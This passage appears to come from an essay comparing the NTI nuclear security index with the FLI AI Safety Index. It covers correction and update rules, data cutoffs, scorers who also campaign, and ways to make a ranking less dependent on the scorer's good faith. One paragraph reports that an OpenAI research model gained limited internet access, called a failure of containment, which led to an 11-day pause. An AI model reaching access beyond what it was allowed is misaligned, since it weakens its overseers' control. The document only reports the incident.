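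The table separates corrections from other changes, because readers need to know whether the scorer had been wrong or a company had changed.

| What happened | What the scorer should do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer made a factual error | Correct the score and every affected rank, and keep the old version online | At once |
| A company did something new | Add a dated entry without changing the grade | Within two weeks |
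| A company withdrew a promise or disclosure | Add a dated entry and mark the old evidence as out of date | Within two weeks |
| The scorer wants to change a question | Announce the change, then recalculate earlier scores | In the next edition |

The two-week limit is arbitrary, but a fixed limit stops the scorer from publishing bad news faster than good news.

### Keeping up with AI developers

NTI (2023) lists earlier editions of the nuclear index from January 2012, January 2014, January 2016, September 2018 and July 2020. The next two appeared in 2023 and 2026, so the gap has grown from two years to about three. FLI publishes much more often, but its grades can become outdated within weeks. Its latest grades use evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

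OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the pause and the company's new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI requires a review before staff start using a new model. FLI's July grade for OpenAI predates the pause and the new rules, so it doesn't reflect them. FLI also recommended in July that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, and the new review may be the change it asked for.

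The pause is also hard to score because it was a cautious response to a failure of containment, the model's internet access. FLI reported in July that OpenAI supported a wider pause in frontier development only if other companies stopped too. In September OpenAI stopped alone, but for 11 days and to deal with a specific problem, so the pause is little evidence of whether it would accept a long one.

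A dated entry could record all this without a new grade by listing the dates, the reason for the pause, the source (here, the company itself) and the indicators affected. FLI should not regrade OpenAI alone, because the ranking would then compare OpenAI's evidence from November with other companies' evidence from June. Regrading all nine companies on a fixed date would be fairer, even if a major event happens earlier.

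NTI has published updates between editions. A year after the first index, *Global Nuclear Security Gains* listed what governments had done since. It listed promises by France and Norway to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism separately from completed ratifications. This was wise, because in the 2014 edition France's score for global norms rose by 17 points while Norway's did not change.

A scorer can also reduce delays by setting its data cutoff after many of its sources publish. Eurasia Group, a consultancy that publishes an index of countries called the Atlas, used to stop collecting data on 31 October. Many of its sources publish in November and December, so it had to leave their figures for the next edition. With a later cutoff, about a third of the indicators now have no delay. An AI scorer could set its cutoff shortly after companies' legal deadlines for publishing reports.

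### Scorers who also campaign

NTI and FLI both campaign on the subjects they score. Sastry and Nayan warned in 2012 that a ranking would let governments claim that such groups were promoting the agenda of American non-proliferation specialists and the US government. The 2026 results are evidence against the claim about the US government, since NTI gave the United States its largest fall ever and criticised the president's orders, but not against the claim about the specialists. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, called the results evidence of "a historic lapse in nuclear security leadership" in *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026). NTI chose the questions, calculated the scores and then used the scores to argue for its own recommendations.

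FLI has a similar conflict of interest when it grades companies on their response to proposed AI laws and on the superintelligence statement. It chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some of them also campaign on AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

The main defence of both organisations is that people who care about a danger are the most likely to pay to measure it, as NTI did when no one else had. A scorer with no policy goals can also have conflicts of interest, as the World Bank did when it sold advice to countries it ranked. A campaigner's motives do not make a fact false, and readers can check many of the facts but have more reason to worry about the choice of questions and the reviewers' judgement.

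Leaving out the two domains closest to FLI's campaigns tests whether its choice of questions affects the ranking. These domains are existential safety and information sharing, which includes the questions about laws and superintelligence. Averaging the published letter grades across the other four domains gives Anthropic 2.68, OpenAI 2.15, Google DeepMind 2.00 and Meta 1.25. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places from FLI's published ranking, and they also swap when all six domains are averaged, so leaving out the two domains is not the cause. The ranking therefore does not seem to depend on FLI's inclusion of the domains closest to its campaigns.

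Several measures would let readers rely less on the scorer's good faith:

- Open data lets critics repeat the calculation and dispute individual facts. NTI offers its scores as a spreadsheet, and FLI publishes its evidence and survey answers but not the reviewers' separate grades.
- User-set weights let readers reduce or remove the influence of a question they reject. NTI has offered this since 2012. FLI could do the same for its domains if it published the unrounded scores.
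- Published disagreement shows where a grade depends on opinion. FLI could add reviewers who oppose its policies and report their average separately, and NTI could print a government's reply beside the score.
- Separate funding protects the scoring team if a result embarrasses the campaigners or their donors.

If users can set the weights, a company can pick the ones that make it look best and advertise the result. The scorer can limit this by publishing each company's best and worst rank across a fixed set of reasonable weightings.

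Separate funding is the hardest of these to arrange. NTI named its funders in the 2014 report, including the investor Warren Buffett and NTI's co-chairman, Ted Turner. This helps readers look for conflicts of interest, but NTI still pays for both its campaigns and the index. A separate body with its own board and a grant lasting several editions would be more independent, as long as donors could not withdraw the money over an unwelcome grade. It would also have to refuse money from AI developers, which could leave it dependent on the same foundations that fund campaigns.
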